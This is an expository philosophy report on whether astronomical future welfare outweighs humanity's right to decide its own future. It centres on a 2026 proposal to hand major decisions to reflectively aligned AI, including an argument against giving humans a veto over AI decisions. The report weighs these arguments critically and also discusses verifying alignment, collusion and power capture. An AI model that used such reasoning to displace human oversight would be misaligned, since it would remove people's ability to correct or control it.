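# Whether astronomical stakes outweigh the value of humanity deciding its own future

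## Procedural value, astronomical stakes and the argument that joins them

Many people think that humanity ought to decide its own future, and that this matters in itself, whether or not humans make the best decisions. An argument from moral philosophy challenges that belief. The future could contain vastly more people than the present, so small differences in how well their lives go could add up to an enormous total. If the value of humanity deciding for itself is limited, a large enough total difference in welfare will exceed it, and when the future is very large, a tiny difference per person can be enough.

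The question has become more practical because some writers on artificial intelligence now propose a hand-off, which would give AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends this partly on the ground that the stakes "simply outweigh the downsides of handoff". The proposal raises the more general question of whether a good enough result can justify taking a decision away from the people whose decision it is.

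### Two ways to value a decision

Outcome value is the value of what results from a decision, which here means mainly the welfare of everyone who will live. Procedural value is the value of how a decision comes about and who makes it, apart from its results.

Suppose two firms hire the same good candidate from the same pool of applicants. One firm published its criteria and let applicants correct mistakes in their files, while the other kept everything secret. The results are identical, so anyone who thinks the open firm did better must value the procedure itself. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) uses a similar case, an AI system that evaluates job applicants, to show that good outcomes and good procedures don't guarantee each other. The system may recommend people from every group at the same rate but give no one a way to contest an error, or its process may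 be transparent and considerate but leave one group worse off for years.

Debates about democracy divide in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes judging it by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, from judging it by qualities inherent in the method, such as its fairness when people disagree. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, list freedom, equality, fairness and collective self-rule among the values that democratic procedures may realise whatever their results. They add that few theorists defend democracy on procedural grounds alone; most also appeal to good consequences. Anyone who values both has to say how they compare when they conflict.

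Self-rule here means that humanity makes the large decisions about its own future, such as whether to settle other planets, what kinds of minds to create, and which values the institutions of the distant future will serve. It is collective, so it does not require that each person get their way. A society can also take expert advice, or elect representatives whom it can later remove, and still rule itself. It stops ruling itself when the final say on these decisions passes to someone or something it can no longer overrule.

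Heidari and Mohseni (2026) offer a reason why deciding for ourselves could matter even if humans decided worse. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, they assume that AI outperforms human researchers at the core tasks of science. They argue that people should still keep, among other things, direction, meaning authority over which questions matter and what the findings mean. They consider the objection that an AI that understood human values perfectly could choose the questions for us. They grant the premise but reply that a community works out what it cares about by deliberating, rather than by discovering fixed facts about its values. Even a correct choice by an AI would therefore bypass the process that gives the choice its authority. They compare this to an election. If a machine could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the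 vote, because the authority of the result comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

Their standard allows AI a large role. They welcome AI that aggregates people's preferences and proposes research agendas, and they would let people delegate many routine choices. But they ask that people set the standards for judging AI proposals, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and keep real authority to reject them. If humanity met these conditions for its largest decisions, it would count as ruling itself, no matter how much of the thinking AI systems did.

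Heidari and Mohseni also defend human direction on different grounds, as an independent check on systems that might err or pursue ends of their own. This reason belongs to outcome value, since it concerns the mistakes a check would prevent. They note that it would weigh less if researchers solved alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and could verify the solution, whereas the reason from self-determination would weigh the same. So someone who opposes AI control only because the AI might make mistakes is disputing which future would go better. The harder position is to accept that the AI-directed future would go better and still want humans to decide.

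The election analogy makes it plausible that procedural value exists, but it doesn't show how much there is. It is easy to insist on holding a vote when the forecast winner would win anyway, but harder when people would die as a result of holding it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that under extreme urgency people may favour faster results over understanding. How much self-rule is worth keeping therefore depends on what would be lost by keeping it, and some philosophers think that loss could be very large.

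### Where the astronomical numbers come from

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives go unlived for every century that humanity delays settling space. The calculation starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With very advanced technology, a civilisation might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources of each star. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Multiplying the stars by the operations, and dividing by what one mind needs, gives

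10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at any one time. At about a century per life, that comes to some 10³⁸ lives per century, or about 10²⁹ for every second of delay. Bostrom also ran the calculation without any simulated people. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans, every second of delay would cost more than 10¹³ potential lives, or ten trillion.

Bostrom concluded that humanity should be careful rather than hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people can now influence would last years or decades. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that humanity never realises its potential would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers who cite the paper usually have in mind the loss of that potential rather than the loss from delay. A wiki entry that shares the paper's title, *Astronomical waste*, suggests the phrase "astronomical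 stakes" for what humanity would lose if its expansion failed or went badly. This report uses the phrase to mean outcome value so large that it exceeds all present concerns, because of how many beings could live on the resources of space.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. As part of this argument, they give estimates of the number of lives in several possible futures. They take these estimates from *How many lives does the future hold?*, in which Newberry (2021) multiplied how long civilisation might last by the number of lives it could support in a century.

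| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The estimate of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future people on Earth rests on fairly modest assumptions. Newberry assumed that the population stays at about 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, and that humanity lasts a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reach the same number by assuming only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each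 century. Either way, future people would outnumber those alive today by more than 10,000 to one.

The larger figures depend on people leaving Earth or on digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Newberry raises the estimate from about 10¹⁰ lives per century to 10¹⁹ because the Sun's total output is about two billion times the power that reaches Earth. Digital minds raise it further because they could live in many more environments than biological people and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently.

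These are the sizes of possible futures, not predictions. The expected number of future lives is the sum of each future's size multiplied by its probability. The largest future given any real credence tends to dominate this sum. For instance, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, but they also test their argument on 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, for readers who do not want the conclusion to depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. Newberry's estimate is about 10³⁰.

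A spread this wide is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a weaker reason to think the true number is small, because optimistic possibilities can raise an expected value far more than pessimistic ones lower it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million years, multiplies it by 100. A more serious doubt is that if the yearly risk of extinction stays high, very long futures are close to impossible whatever anyone does now. Schmidt and Barrett note that the case for caring about the very distant future arguably depends on this risk falling to a very low level after the next century or so, and call that assumption controversial.

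### The swamping argument

A limited procedural value looks fragile next to numbers like these. The swamping argument turns that impression into a conclusion by way of four premises:

1. Procedural value and outcome value lie on one scale, so that some amount of welfare is worth as much as humanity's self-rule.
2. The procedural value of humanity deciding its own future is bounded: it is never more than some finite amount, P.
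3. Outcome value grows in proportion to the number of future lives, N.
4. There is a welfare gap, g, in favour of the AI-directed future. That is, the average life would go better by the amount g than in a human-directed future.

It helps to measure everything in good lives, where one unit is the welfare of one person who lives well from birth to death. Let w be the average welfare per life in the human-directed future, and give that future the full procedural value P. Its total value is then Nw + P. The AI-directed future has no procedural value of this kind, but its average welfare is w + g, so its total value is N(w + g). The AI-directed future is better whenever

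N(w + g) > Nw + P, which simplifies to N × g > P.

The term w has dropped out, so the argument would hold even if the human-directed future were magnificent, provided that the alternative were slightly better. Dividing both sides by N shows that the gap g must exceed P ÷ N. Since P stays fixed, this threshold shrinks towards zero as the future grows.

Suppose self-rule is worth as much as 100 good lives for each of 10 billion people, which makes P equal to 10¹² good lives. If humanity stays on Earth and N is 10¹⁴, the gap must exceed 1% of a good life, or nearly ten months of an eighty-year life. A gap that large is possible, but no one could take it for granted. If N is 10²⁴, the gap need only exceed a trillionth of a good life, or a few thousandths of a second. If N is 10⁴⁵, it need only exceed 10⁻³³ of a good life, which is less time than light takes to cross a proton.

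Placing a higher value on self-rule does little to help its case in the largest future. If self-rule is worth a million good lives per person, P rises to 10¹⁶. In the Earthbound future, the average life would then have to improve by more than 100 good lives to outweigh self-rule, which is more than any difference that seems realistic. In the largest future, the threshold rises only from 10⁻³³ to 10⁻²⁹ of a good life.

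Ordinary trade-offs support the premise of a common scale. People accept delay and expense for a fair procedure, but only up to a point, and in a war or a natural disaster they often let officials act without the usual consultation. The premise that the value of self-rule is bounded draws support from the fact that self-rule looks like a good that a limited number of people exercise at a particular time. If ten billion people settle humanity's course together, their doing so does not obviously become more valuable because distant galaxies are later inhabited.

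The claim that outcome value grows with the number of lives depends on what Bostrom calls an aggregative view, on which one person's welfare does not count for less just because many other people are also happy. The view must also not discount welfare heavily for being far in the future. Bostrom observes that only some significant part of value needs to behave this way. Schmidt and Barrett mention two families of views that resist the claim. One family is person-affecting views, on which bringing new happy people into existence is neither good nor bad. These views threaten Bostrom's calculation more directly than they threaten the swamping argument, because the calculation counts lives that would otherwise never begin, while the swamping argument concerns how well a fixed number of lives go. They may still be a problem for the swamping argument, because the two futures would probably contain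 different people, and then nobody in one would be better off than they would have been in the other.

Non-aggregative views are a bigger obstacle to the swamping argument. They hold that a larger harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others. The argument is most striking when each future person gains almost nothing, but on these views, such small gains cannot be added together.

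The welfare gap, g, is an average over everything that might happen, including the chance that AI direction goes badly. If g were negative, the same arithmetic would favour human control just as overwhelmingly. No one can estimate a difference in welfare to within 10⁻³³ of a good life, so in a very large future the conclusion depends in practice on whether g is positive or negative, not on whether it exceeds the threshold. When the size of the future is uncertain, one can replace N with the expected number of lives only if g would be about the same in small futures as in large ones.

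The closest published argument to this reasoning is Schmidt and Barrett's Stakes-Sensitivity Argument, which they adapt from Greaves and MacAskill and apply to the choice of institutions. Its first premise is that when the stakes for the value of outcomes are very high, they largely outweigh other considerations, such as justice and legitimacy. The second is that choices among institutions that significantly affect the long-term future have very high stakes. The conclusion is that the consequences of those institutions should largely determine which ones we choose. Schmidt and Barrett find the argument simple and powerful, and report that many people find it hard to accept.

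Its main support is the intuition that saving many lives in an emergency seems to justify setting other concerns aside. The swamping argument explains this effect of high stakes by claiming that one value has an upper limit and the other does not. Emergencies alone do not establish that explanation. They suggest that consultation may give way when many people would otherwise die, but it is a further step to say that it should also give way to an improvement too small for anyone to notice, so long as enough people receive it.

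The main replies to the swamping argument reject either the common scale or the bound on P. Some people reject the common scale by treating self-rule as a side constraint, a moral limit on what one may do even for the sake of a better result. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly treats legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are admissible, not as a preference to weigh against efficiency. Others give self-rule lexical priority over welfare, so that no gain in welfare makes up for any loss of self-rule. They also reject the common scale, because they allow no rate of exchange between the two values. A third group accepts the common scale but denies that P has a fixed upper limit, because they think procedural value grows with the number of people who would live under self-rule.

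## The 2026 proposal to hand major decisions to AI

Matthew Adelstein, who publishes as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote his defence of hand-off as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The essay contains the fullest recent version of the swamping argument. It also applies the argument to a particular proposal, which makes it easier to see what the argument assumes and what happens if an assumption is wrong.

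### The proposal and its conditions

Adelstein argues that humanity should eventually hand major decisions to AI, and that the AI systems in charge should be philosophically reflective. Such systems would examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response, instead of preserving the values humans hold now. A person could accept either claim without the other.

Adelstein argues for AI control on grounds of virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped humans without any. Superintelligent systems, far more capable than any human, could better solve problems such as how to divide up the resources of space, and some of these problems may arise too fast for human institutions to handle. He doubts it would be enough for humans to stay in charge and take AI advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong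 rarely stop eating it, and he expects people to ignore AI advice in the same way when it is strange or requires sacrifice.

He would hand over most critical decisions only to systems that met six conditions. The first is alignment, which would require strong evidence that the systems were not secretly pursuing other ends, either from how they behaved when they had a chance to misbehave or from research into their internal workings. The second is philosophical aptitude, which professional philosophers could help assess. Third, the systems would have to avoid lock-in by remaining willing to revise their values unless they had strong reason to think they had found the right ones. Fourth, they would need to be coherent, changing their preferences only for good reasons. Fifth, they would need enough intelligence for the decisions in question. Sixth, they would need a record of good decisions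 in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and there would be a period in which humans mostly made the big decisions in consultation with AI.

Hand-off could happen gradually. A society might grant political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber human voters, or rival groups might agree to let AIs decide because each expected the AIs to take its side. Adelstein compares the result to representative democracy, but the comparison holds only if humans could remove the AIs as voters can remove their representatives. He suggests that an early hand-off should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If that process worked, humans would keep the final say and lose little self-rule.

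Reversibility, however, is hard to reconcile with another of Adelstein's arguments. He opposes giving humans a veto over AI decisions because, he argues, a novice with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make Carlsen play worse. A right to take back control is also a veto, and people would be most tempted to use it when the AIs recommended something important that most humans disliked, which is when he thinks AI judgement would be most valuable. The swamping argument matters most for a hand-off that humans cannot undo, because they would then lose all of the procedural value, P.

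### How much better the AI-directed future would be

To estimate the gain, Adelstein ranks three kinds of future. In an optimal world, people or AIs use resources according to the right set of values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, which is more like the present one, nobody steers events by any particular set of moral values. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world, so an unguided world would have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

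He expects a successful hand-off to produce the optimal world if there are objective facts about value, as moral realism holds, and the compromise world if there are not. Without hand-off, he expects the unguided world. On these guesses, hand-off would make the future at least ten times as valuable, and perhaps more than a hundred times.

The guesses are so extreme because Adelstein thinks a civilisation could lose almost everything by getting one difficult question wrong. His example comes from population ethics, which studies how to compare futures containing different people. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. If maximising total welfare means creating vast numbers of barely good lives, critical-level theorists' ideal world might have only about 1% of the value that totalists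 think possible, and critical-level theorists might consider the totalists' ideal world worse than nothing. If no view is objectively right, AIs could act like a parliament in which each view holds seats in proportion to the number of humans who would accept it after careful reflection.

This differs from the simple swamping argument, which fixes the number of future lives, N, and compares their average welfare. In Adelstein's version, much of the gain could come from creating more happy minds. If N_A and N_H are the numbers of lives in the AI-directed and human-directed futures, and w_A and w_H are their average welfare, hand-off produces the better future when

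N_A × w_A − N_H × w_H > P.

Person-affecting views, on which adding happy people has no value, therefore pose a bigger problem for his version. He replies in a note that on many such views it is still better to create happy minds that are psychologically continuous with existing people. On other person-affecting views, he says, the futures may be impossible to compare, so that neither is better. Hand-off would then not make things worse, but it would also lack the enormous gain that was supposed to outweigh self-rule.

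### From a quadrillion minds to one lost vote

Adelstein starts with a figure from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that there could be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) digital minds for every human. He warns against taking the number too literally. Assuming that AIs are more likely than humans to consider the interests of digital minds, he concludes that hand-off would, in expectation, greatly benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost a say.

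He doesn't explain how a quadrillion becomes billions, but the missing step is easy to supply. Suppose ten billion humans lose their say. A quadrillion digital minds for each of them makes 10²⁵ minds. If hand-off raises each mind's chance of a major benefit by just one in a million, the expected number of beneficiaries is

10²⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁹,

which is a billion for each human. The estimate leaves a great deal of room for error. If there were only a billion digital minds per human, and hand-off raised their chance of a major benefit by ten percentage points, it would still benefit a hundred million beings for every human who lost a say.

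The number of humans cancels out of this calculation. If one person's share in self-rule is worth p good lives, and there are 10¹⁵ future lives for each such person, the welfare gap, g, needs to exceed only p ÷ 10¹⁵. When p is 100, the threshold is 10⁻¹³ of a good life, about a quarter of a millisecond of an eighty-year life.

Adelstein says that taking away one person's vote would have been worth it if doing so had prevented a global war that wiped out a continent. Few people would disagree, and a populous continent has roughly enough people to compare with "billions". But the example differs from hand-off in two important ways.

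The example trades the vote for lives that would otherwise end violently, and preventing harm may justify more than providing benefits does. Some of the gains Adelstein expects also come from preventing harm. He fears that humans will ignore the interests of digital minds and allow suffering on a cosmic scale, and the war is a fair comparison for that. It is a poor comparison for moving from a compromise world to an optimal one, because people in the compromise world may already be doing very well. Someone could agree about the war and still refuse to give up self-rule to make a good future ten times better.

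The war example also removes only one person's vote. Humanity would still rule itself without that vote, but not if everyone lost theirs. A language survives the death of any one speaker but dies with the last, and its loss is greater than the sum of what each earlier death took from it. If self-rule is similar, multiplying the value of one vote by ten billion won't give its value. The swamping argument could still succeed, because a larger P can still be finite, and a large enough future would outweigh it. But the war example shows only that one person's vote can be outweighed, which is not evidence that P is finite.

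Adelstein also thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. He points out that nobody demands that uninformed people vote on which cancer treatments to develop, and that few object to denying children the vote. If he is right, P is zero, so the astronomical stakes have nothing to outweigh. He adds that refusing the hand-off would disenfranchise digital minds, and that a compromise could leave the solar system to humans. He offers the swamping argument as a fallback for readers who still think human self-rule matters in itself.

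### Whether outcome value keeps growing

All of this multiplication assumes that twice as many good lives are worth twice as much. MacAskill (2025) and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse examine that assumption in an essay in the series *Better Futures*. They ask how hard it would be to reach a future with at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. Adelstein cites the series in support of his ranking, so their answer matters for both the ranking and the multiplication. MacAskill considers only the value of outcomes and sets aside whether a great future must also come about through a just process.

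On a linear view, each additional parcel of resources can add the same amount of value, however much value exists elsewhere. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The society would also have to use its resources well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best uses are probably far better than almost all others. If so, a happy civilisation spread across the universe could still miss most of the available value. Adelstein's ranking looks much less strange on this view.

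But linear views can seem fanatical. They rank a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction far above a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a person could hold such a view about value and still accept a moral rule against taking the gamble, but they think something is wrong with the ranking itself. This is one reason to suppose that the value of an outcome is bounded, so that no future, however large, could exceed a certain amount of value.

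The swamping argument can fail if the value of outcomes has a low enough ceiling. Suppose each block of welfare closes half the remaining distance to the ceiling. A human-directed future with ten blocks reaches 99.9% of the ceiling, so an AI-directed future can be better by at most 0.1% of it. If self-rule is worth 1% of the ceiling, no improvement in welfare could make up for losing it. Adding welfare to both futures would strengthen the case for self-rule, because both would move closer to the ceiling and the difference between them would shrink.

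MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few bounded views behave like this in practice. The most natural ones limit the value of the whole universe, which is probably so large that humanity can affect only a tiny part of that value. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually levels off is almost straight, so humanity's contribution would still grow roughly in proportion to its resources. To avoid this, a view has to limit the value of the difference humanity makes, and set that limit low enough for humanity to approach it.

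Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good things with bad. One method applies the limit to good things and bad things separately, then adds the results. Suppose a utopia around one star reaches half the limit on good things, and the view treats bad things symmetrically. A civilisation that occupied all 10²² stars within reach, and devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, would produce a star system's worth of them, enough to cancel at least half of the achievable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also find it implausible that the badness of suffering has a limit. If it has none, the swamping argument applies again in another form, because an AI-directed future with slightly less suffering per life could outweigh any fixed P if there were enough lives.

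The other method subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the limit to what remains. Self-rule is least likely to be outweighed on this kind of bounded view, but the view has odd consequences. If good and bad exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding one utopia around a single star could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If the value of bad futures has no lower limit, the view may also favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

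Bounding the value of outcomes is therefore a real reply to the swamping argument, though narrower than it first appears. It would also undermine Adelstein's ranking. In an illustration by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a solar-system utopia has 0.01% of the best feasible value on an unbounded view and 80% on two bounded ones. Someone who gave the three views equal credence might average these figures and get 53%. But that average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, and other ways of putting the views on a common scale can give very different results.

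### How many lives to expect

People can doubt that the future will be astronomically large whatever they believe about how value adds up. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe humanity faces great danger should expect a much shorter future than the astronomical estimates suggest. He challenges the claim that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) has astronomical value. He suggests that the same reasoning should lower the value of other attempts to improve the long-term future, because nobody knows how long the improvement will last.

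In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. Adding up the value of every future century, weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one, and if it is 0.1%, nearly a thousand. Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. For instance, value might grow with the square of the number of centuries, or with the cube if humanity settled space in every direction at a constant speed.

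The table combines his formulas with the earlier example in which self-rule is worth 10¹² good lives. It assumes that there are ten billion lives per century at the start and that any growth in value comes from additional people. For each level of risk, the last column gives the welfare gap, in good lives per person, above which the AI-directed future would be better.

| Growth in value | Worth of the future at 20% risk, in present centuries | Gap needed | Worth of the future at 0.1% risk, in present centuries | Gap needed |
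|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25 | 999 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 20 | 5 | 999,000 | 0.0001 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 0.6 | 2 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cubic | 2,420 | 0.04 | 6 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At 20% risk without growth, the average life would have to improve by the value of 25 good lives, which is hard to imagine for anything like a human life. Even with cubic growth, the improvement would have to be about 4% of the value of a good life. In such a world, self-rule would be a serious consideration against welfare.

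The time of perils hypothesis is the usual way to reconcile high present risk with an enormous expected future. It holds that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The expected value of the future depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, with no growth in value, the future is worth about 640 present centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the future is worth only about four, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period. Thorstad examines hopes that greater wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets will end the danger quickly, and finds none of them convincing. For example, colonies on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but might not protect it from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease.

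His argument lowers N most for people who are confident that the risk will stay high. Someone who is 99% sure of this, but gives a 1% chance to the most optimistic entry in the table, should still expect about 6 × 10²⁰ lives. Adelstein also relies on large futures dominating the expected value. When a reader suggested that builders might prefer a few very large minds to a vast number of smaller ones, he replied that even a small chance of mass production would make most expected minds digital. His arithmetic is correct, but the argument then depends on an unlikely possibility, which is what made linear views seem fanatical.

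Thorstad also leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by bringing civilisation under a single entity capable of managing the risks. Adelstein expects something similar, since he lists existential threats among the problems that AIs would handle better. If AI could reduce the risks this way, high risk could strengthen the case for hand-off. Suppose that existential risk is 20% per century forever under human control, but 0.1% under AI control. Even with no growth and no difference in average welfare, the AI-directed future would contain about 10¹³ more expected lives, ten times the assumed value of self-rule. But people who think AI control would itself be dangerous can use the same calculation to argue against hand-off.

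### When the sign of the gap is uncertain

The welfare gap can favour either side too. Large numbers magnify whichever difference exists, but they cannot show who would govern better.

Suppose that the future will contain 10²⁴ lives and that self-rule is worth 10¹² good lives. If hand-off goes well, the average life improves by 1% of a good life, and if it goes badly, the average life worsens by the same amount. Let q be the chance that it goes well. The AI-directed future has the higher expected value when

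10²⁴ × [0.01q − 0.01(1 − q)] > 10¹², which simplifies to q > 0.50000000005.

At a 60% chance of success, hand-off has an expected gain of 2 × 10²¹ good lives, two billion times the value of self-rule. At 40%, it has an expected loss of the same size. The value of self-rule could change the decision only if the chances of success and failure were within about one part in ten billion of each other.

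Success also need not be as good as failure is bad. If the chance of success is 60%, but failure would lower average welfare by 2% of a good life instead of 1%, the expected change per life is

0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.02 = −0.002.

Hand-off now loses 2 × 10²¹ good lives in expectation even though it will probably succeed. Adelstein accepts that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and his six conditions are meant to make that unlikely. The case for hand-off therefore depends mainly on whether anyone could tell that a system met those conditions.

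Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest to check. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed it on Forethought's podcast. One suggestion was to let AIs design the tests for later AIs, and another was to train AIs with different standards of evidence and see whether they reached the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. His objection is serious because the AIs that design a test may share the errors it should detect, and agreement among AIs could reflect similar training. They also discussed whether humans could recognise superhuman philosophy, and whether developers would select against moral conclusions they found weird and so lock in mediocre values. A system that passed every human test might then have learned to agree with humans, which would defeat the purpose of handing decisions to it.

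One reader objected that if human values are badly wrong, it is unclear why AIs aligned with them would adopt better ones. If they did, people might reasonably call them misaligned. Adelstein's answer is to direct the AIs to pursue what is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values. That gives alignment a consistent meaning but makes it harder to verify. People could no longer treat disagreement with human values as a warning sign, since they would be hoping for some disagreement.

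The readers' best objection concerns power. Governments and companies can rewrite an AI system in ways they can't rewrite a human official, so whoever controlled the systems after hand-off would control every institution that relied on them. Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by powerful companies or states would presumably not be virtuous, so they would not meet his conditions. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous systems, wait for hand-off, and then take control of them. In the essay, Adelstein suggests an international project, or a requirement that leading AIs from different companies agree on a plan while independent investigators check for collusion. These measures would help, but they would have to keep working after hand-off, when the reward for defeating them would be far greater.

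All of these doubts are reasons to wait for better evidence, and Adelstein says that his essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when. MacAskill favours aiming first for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many futures remain possible and society makes its major decisions reflectively. Under the first example's assumptions, raising the chance of a successful hand-off from 60% to 61% would be worth 2 × 10²⁰ good lives. If a century's delay forfeited a ten-millionth of the future, and the average future life is a good one, the loss would be only 10¹⁷ good lives. But if waiting raised the risk of extinction by even 0.02 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the gain.

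## Democratic theory's exception for grave injustice

The conflict between letting people decide and getting good outcomes long predates proposals to hand decisions to AI. Anyone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves has to say what should happen when a majority votes for something terrible, such as banning a minority's religion. Most theorists of democracy think a court or some other unelected body may block it. A defender of hand-off could therefore claim to apply the same exception to a much larger case.

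Halstead named the exception in *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (2016). He argues that almost all democratic theorists accept it but have overlooked how often it would apply.

### When democracy may give way

Halstead calls a procedure democratic if it gives every member of a group an equal say or an equal opportunity to have one. By this definition, a court that overturns popular laws is undemocratic even if voters created the court. He also separates outcomes that are just because of how they came about from outcomes that are just or unjust in themselves. If two people bet £10 on a fair coin toss, the winner should get the money only because of how the coin landed. Genocide is unjust no matter which procedure leads to it, and Halstead calls this substantive injustice.

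Pure proceduralists would use democratic procedures whatever the results. Halstead finds almost no one who believes this, naming only Jeremy Waldron, who arguably defended the view in 1999 and later seems to have moved away from it. Pure instrumentalists would use whichever procedure gives the best results. Most other theorists accept a hybrid, on which an equal say matters in itself but only within limits. On the weaker hybrid, people should use democracy unless it produces even mild injustice. On the stronger hybrid, they should accept mild injustice for the sake of an equal say and give up democracy only to prevent severe injustice.

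The table shows what each view implies when an undemocratic procedure would avoid the problem and no democratic one would.

| View | Democracy would produce mild injustice | Democracy would produce severe injustice | Democracy would produce a just future that is less good than it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure proceduralism | Keep democracy | Keep democracy | Keep democracy |
| Stronger hybrid | Keep democracy | Replace it | Keep democracy |
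| Weaker hybrid | Replace it | Replace it | Keep democracy |
| Pure instrumentalism | Replace it | Replace it | Replace it, if welfare counts as well as justice |

Halstead's examples of the stronger hybrid include the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Joshua Cohen. Christiano would let voters decide how to distribute wealth once everyone has enough to live on, but would allow undemocratic institutions to protect liberal rights and that economic minimum. He accepts that this gives democracy only a limited scope. Cohen thinks political equality normally overrides other considerations, except the most fundamental requirements of justice. He says decisions should advance the general welfare, but does not list it as an exception.

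Both hybrids share the principle of high stakes instrumentalism. Suppose a society could feasibly use a procedure from either of two sets, S1 and S2. If every procedure in S1 would actually produce a high stakes error and no procedure in S2 would, the society ought to use one from S2 because of the results. Halstead defines a high stakes error as a severely unjust outcome.

The principle applies to one decision, or one set of decisions, at a time, so a parliament that would persecute a minority may lose its power over religion but keep its power over taxes. The principle can also support democracy, since a dictatorship that produces severe injustice should give way to voters if they alone would avoid it. When a democratic and an undemocratic procedure would both avoid severe injustice, the principle gives no reason to prefer either, so the value of an equal say can still decide the choice.

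### Two reasons for the exception

Theorists can reach this principle in two ways, and the difference matters for the swamping argument. Some think that grave injustice outweighs the right to a say. On this view, taking the decision away from voters is a real and regrettable loss, but a smaller one than the injustice would be. Others think that nobody has a right to a say in committing a grave injustice. On this view, a majority has no right to ban a religion, so a court that blocks the ban takes away nothing the majority was entitled to.

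If injustice outweighs the right to a say, procedural value can be compared with at least one kind of bad outcome, which gives some support to the swamping argument's premise of a common scale. If nobody has that right in such cases, there is no comparison, because the procedural value, P, is zero there and could be infinite in every other case. Someone who accepts the exception for this second reason has conceded nothing about how much self-rule is worth when people are deciding something they are entitled to decide, such as whether to settle for a good future when a better one is available.

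### Whether undemocratic procedures would do better

High stakes instrumentalism implies that there should be less democracy only when combined with a further premise, that in most areas of policy only undemocratic procedures would avoid severe injustice. Halstead calls this premise the superiority of undemocratic procedures. He does not defend it and says he is unsure whether it is true.

He does defend a claim that would make half of it plausible: every existing democracy often produces severe injustice in most areas of policy. In 2010, American jails and prisons held 560,000 people for non-violent drug offences, though many illegal drugs are less dangerous than legal pastimes such as horse riding. His other examples include the war on terror, climate policy, factory farming, immigration controls and low spending on foreign aid. To test whether voters are responsible, he asks whether these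 policies would change if majority opinion did. He thinks they probably would, and infers that a different democratic procedure would probably repeat the mistakes.

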